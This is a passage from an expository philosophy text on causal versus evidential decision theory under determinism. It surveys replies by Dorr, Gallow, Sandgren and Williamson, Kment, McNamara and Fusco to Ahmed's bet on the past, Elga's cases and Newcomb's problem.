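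This version of counterfactuals lets a causalist affirm D in Elga's first case. It also gives the right answer about Ahmed's bet. If Suzie raised her hand, the microscopic past would be one that led to her raising it, so P would be false and she would lose $1. If she lowered it, she would win $1. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the million in the box is a large-scale fact, so it can stay fixed and she takes both boxes.

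A change in the bet makes trouble for Dorr. In a version that Gallow adapts from Ahmed, the agent is certain of the laws and certain that the universe began in a particular state *c*:

| | It began in state *c* | It began in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

She is sure to get $10 from *a* and only $1 from *b*. But on Dorr's account, if she takes *a*, she must think that *b* would have paid $11, because the universe would have begun differently if she had taken it. If she takes *b*, she must think that *a* would have paid nothing. Bet *b* looks $1 better either way, so CDT recommends it. Lewis's account leads to the same mistake if the columns instead represent whether a miracle occurs.

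According to Gallow, Dorr thinks decisions like these are so remote from ordinary life that we should not trust our judgements about them. But a defender of Lewis's miracles could say the same about Ahmed's original bet, and then neither bet would help us choose between the two accounts.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow wants to hold the past fixed in one of these bets and the laws in the other, so he gives up claim 4, which lets us combine separate claims about what would have been true. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models whose variables must be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. One correct model contains the agent's choice and whether there is a miracle. Her choice does not influence whether there is a miracle in that model, so there would still have been none if she had chosen differently. Another correct model contains her choice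 and the initial conditions, which likewise would have been the same if she had chosen differently. No correct model contains all three variables, because the initial conditions and the absence of miracles together fix her choice.

CDT then recommends bet *a* in both of Gallow's cases and two boxes in Newcomb's problem. His theory gives no answer when the agent must bet on the conjunction that the universe began in state *c* and there are no miracles. Gallow accepts this because he finds it unclear whether the conjunction is beyond her control.

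The whole can be under her control even if neither part is. Gallow shows this with a coin that nobody has flipped. You could not have made it land heads or made it land tails, because it might have landed the other way. But you could have made it land one way or the other by flipping it. So "it lands neither heads nor tails" was under your control, although neither half was.

In Ahmed's version of the bet, unlike Gallow's, Suzie does not know which kind of past she has. If her act does not influence P, then under CDT she still uses the same credence in P to evaluate both bets, so Bet 1 is still $9 better. Holding both the past and the laws fixed is therefore not enough to lead her to take Bet 2.

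Elga mentions another proposal, which Daniel Nolan, Schwarz, and Timothy Luke Williamson with Alexander Sandgren have explored, that evaluates counterfactuals using impossible worlds as well as possible ones. The agent could then suppose that she keeps her hand down in a world where the past and the laws both require her to raise it. The zeros in Elga's table no longer have to be zero, so a causalist can give the answers he wants in both of Elga's cases. But the same difficulty arises, because Suzie still takes Bet 1 if P is held fixed.

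Williamson and Sandgren also suggest reinterpreting phrases such as "the actual laws". Philosophers usually treat this phrase as a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world. If it instead meant the laws of whichever world Suzie was imagining, P would be false in a deterministic world where she raised her hand, and she could not win $10 there. This would lead her to choose Bet 2, but Ahmed can reply that Billy's bet is about our laws and that she understands him. Elga observes that both proposals give up fairly basic assumptions, so their appeal depends on what their supporters can offer instead.

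### Discounting what the laws exclude

A less drastic reply is to keep the usual counterfactuals but hold that only some of them should guide a choice. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) imagine Simone, who is 99% sure of a proposition about the past. If she accepts a bet on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will refuse the bet.

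Under CDT, the value of accepting is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, so she should accept. Sandgren and Williamson agree that she would win a car if the proposition were true and she accepted. They think she should ignore this, because she knows she could win only if something broke the laws, so betting in the hope of winning would be wishful thinking.

Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

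1. For each act, the agent sets aside any dependency hypothesis under which she is certain that the act would break the laws.
2. She adjusts her credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1.
3. She works out the act's causal expected utility from the adjusted credences.

When Simone considers accepting, the only hypothesis left is the one on which she loses $10, so she refuses. Suzie sets aside P when she considers Bet 1 and not-P when she considers Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, as far as the agent knows, neither act would break a law of nature, whether the box is full or empty. She therefore sets nothing aside and takes both boxes.

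The theory's recommendation changes if the agent is certain that the laws guarantee a correct prediction. Taking both boxes when the opaque one is full would then break the laws, as would taking one when it is empty. Following the three steps, she values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000, so she takes one. People who would take both boxes even when the predictor is infallible must reject this result or explain the predictor's success without appealing to the laws.

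Selective CDT does not solve all of Elga's problem either. Elga notes that Sandgren and Williamson do not intend it to handle the bet on the laws by itself, and would combine it with another reply to do so.

Kment makes a similar change. According to Elga's summary, an agent evaluating an act first assumes that the act is compatible with every truth beyond her influence. Raising her hand is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, and lowering it only if P is true, so Suzie chooses Bet 2. McNamara reports that Kment compares taking Bet 1 to accepting a bet that one will not accept that very bet.

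Unless Kment limits which truths count, however, the assumption makes the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depend on what she believes about determinism. If she is certain of determinism, she believes that the past and the laws are compatible only with the act she will in fact perform. Assuming that taking one box is compatible with them then amounts to assuming that she will take one box, so she should be 99% confident that the million is there. She would take one box, as EDT recommends. If she thinks that the laws leave her choice open, the assumption gives her no evidence about the prediction, and she takes both boxes.

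Joyce, by contrast, denies that these cases are real decisions. As Fusco describes his view, if D is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, although she does not know which, so decision theory should advise her only about what to do if D is false. This protects CDT from Ahmed's bets, but it also seems to imply that if determinism is true, an ordinary choice between tea and coffee is not a real decision. Ahmed insists that a decision theory should apply to the choices people face, whatever we discover about the laws.

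### Letting the context choose

McNamara thinks CDT goes wrong by using one reading of counterfactuals for every decision. What we hold fixed depends on which questions matter in the context. Suppose a coin is already in the air, you decline a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. We say you would have won if you had accepted, because we hold the result fixed even though it came after your choice. We would not say so if accepting had meant tossing a different coin, because the result would then have depended on what you did.

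The question that matters in a decision usually corresponds to the columns of the decision table. McNamara requires its possible answers to be causally independent of the agent's acts and compatible with each of them. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether the proposed law is true. If the agent holds the answer fixed, the value of affirming the law equals her credence in it, so she affirms it.

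In Betting on the Past, Suzie cannot hold fixed both whether P is true and whether the laws hold, because together they would settle which bet she takes. McNamara thinks that it is therefore indeterminate what would have happened if she had acted otherwise. The theory gives weight to every way of comparing worlds that the context leaves open, which here is all of them. Her credence that an act would have some result then equals her credence in the result given the act, so CDT, like EDT, recommends Bet 2.

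In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, and holding the answer fixed leads the agent to take both boxes. A one-boxer might want to hold fixed whether the predictor was right, as Horgan does. McNamara's requirement of causal independence rules this out, because once the prediction is made, the agent's act determines whether it was right.

McNamara's theory explains why the bets and Newcomb's problem seem different, but it depends partly on judging which questions matter. Elga mentions the general idea but cautions that a person might face a choice that combines his two cases, and it would then be unclear whether she should hold the laws or the past fixed.

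### Laws as predictors

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco discusses that combined choice as part of a reply to Elga. She treats a law of nature as an excellent predictor. If the agent is confident of D, then as she becomes more confident that she will raise her hand, she should also become more confident that D, applied to the world in 1900, predicted this. The agent's expectations about her own act therefore affect her credence in H.

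She illustrates why this matters with an example set in two New Jersey towns. You are in Hoboken, and a predictor has left $10 there if the predictor expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if the predictor expected you to go there. If you are 75% sure that the predictor expected you to stay, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75. But if you get on the bus to Secaucus, you become more confident that the predictor foresaw it, and by the time you arrive you think going was the better choice. If you stay, you will likewise think staying was better.

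In Skyrms's model of deliberation, you would stay in Hoboken because staying looks better at the start. Fusco's version permits either choice, since each is ratifiable. Her reply to Elga depends on the fact that learning about the prizes can change your credences before you act.

Elga's proof assumes that the agent calculates with the same credences in both cases. Fusco argues that an agent who starts with the same credences may end up with different ones. When she is offered the bet on the laws, she becomes more confident that she will raise her hand and that H is true, but if she is offered the Newcomb prizes instead, she becomes more confident that she will not raise it and that H is false. The letters in Elga's table can then have different values in the two cases, so his inequalities no longer conflict.

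If the agent faces both cases at once, Fusco thinks she should compare the prizes. Suppose that keeping her hand down wins the usual extra $1,000, and an eccentric offers her a further sum for being right about D. If he offers $100, keeping her hand down still dominates. If he offers $2,000, she may raise it, because as she does she becomes confident that D predicted this and that she will win the $2,000. Causalists need not object, because with a prize this large the combined choice is no longer a Newcomb problem.

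This is a good answer to the proof that compares the two cases, but it does not affect Elga's shorter proof about a single decision. If Suzie ends up more than 50% confident in D, she cannot hold both D and H fixed while she supposes each act, however her credences have shifted. Both of the simple methods tried earlier also still fail after the shift. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in D and is now practically certain that she will raise her hand. If she keeps the past fixed, D is almost certainly false supposing she does not raise it, so denying D looks better than affirming it. If she keeps the laws fixed, she still raises her hand in the Newcomb case.

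Fusco could hold only D fixed in one case and only H in the other, but her solution would then depend on changing both what is fixed and the credences. She declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and thinks practical advice need not depend on the answer. But it seems to matter in Elga's cases, since each of his two answers relies on holding a different one fixed. And in Ahmed's bet, if P is fixed, Bet 1 remains $9 better however Suzie's credences shift.

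### Ahmed's case for evidential decision theory

The replies give up different assumptions and lead to different choices:

| Reply | What it gives up | Ahmed's bet | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorr | An exactly fixed past | Bet 2 | Both boxes |
| Gallow | Combining what would have been true | Bet 1, if P is fixed | Both boxes |
| Impossible worlds | Considering only possible worlds | Bet 1, if P is fixed | Both boxes |
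| Sandgren and Williamson | Giving weight to every outcome | Bet 2 | Both, unless the laws guarantee a match |
| Kment | Evaluating acts without assuming they are possible | Bet 2 | One, if she is certain of determinism and all unaffected truths count |
| McNamara | A single reading for every decision | Bet 2 | Both boxes |
| Fusco | The same credences in different decisions | Bet 1, if P is fixed | Both boxes |

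Ahmed concludes that CDT is false and that the argument does not refute EDT. EDT recommends Bet 2 because taking it is conclusive evidence that Suzie will win. EDT also recommends affirming a law that the agent thinks is probably true, as long as her own act is not strong evidence against it. An evidentialist need not decide whether the past or the laws would have been different if she had acted differently, because she considers only what is likely to be true given each act.

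Ahmed illustrates the causalist's mistake with a bet on tennis. An oracle says that Roger Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Rafael Nadal, but that Nadal will win all those on clay. If the next match is on clay, you should bet on Nadal, because the second fact is more relevant. Ahmed thinks CDT is like betting on Federer, because it compares Suzie's acts across a range of nearby worlds even though she knows that the actual world is one where Bet 1 loses or Bet 2 wins. Several causalists have conceded much of this. Sandgren and Williamson discard the outcomes that Suzie knows cannot happen, and McNamara's theory recommends the same bet as EDT.

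An evidentialist still has to take one box in Newcomb's problem and raise her hand in Elga's version of it. Anyone who finds the argument for two boxes compelling will think EDT is as wrong in both cases as CDT is about Suzie's bet, and so has reason to look for a repaired causal theory instead.

The repair has its own problem if it applies only when the laws guarantee a match between act and past. Suppose the laws instead make a match 99.9% likely whichever act Suzie chooses. No outcome now breaks the laws, so under Selective CDT she discards none of them and returns to Bet 1, which loses her 98.9 cents on average. Bet 2 would gain her the same amount. Under EDT she prefers Bet 2 whenever a match is more than about 91% likely, a threshold that depends on the size of the prizes.

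Causalists can defend the sudden change by saying that Suzie now has some chance of winning $10 by raising her hand, whereas before this was impossible. They give the same reason for taking both of Newcomb's boxes when the predictor is almost always right, and evidentialists will find it no more persuasive here.
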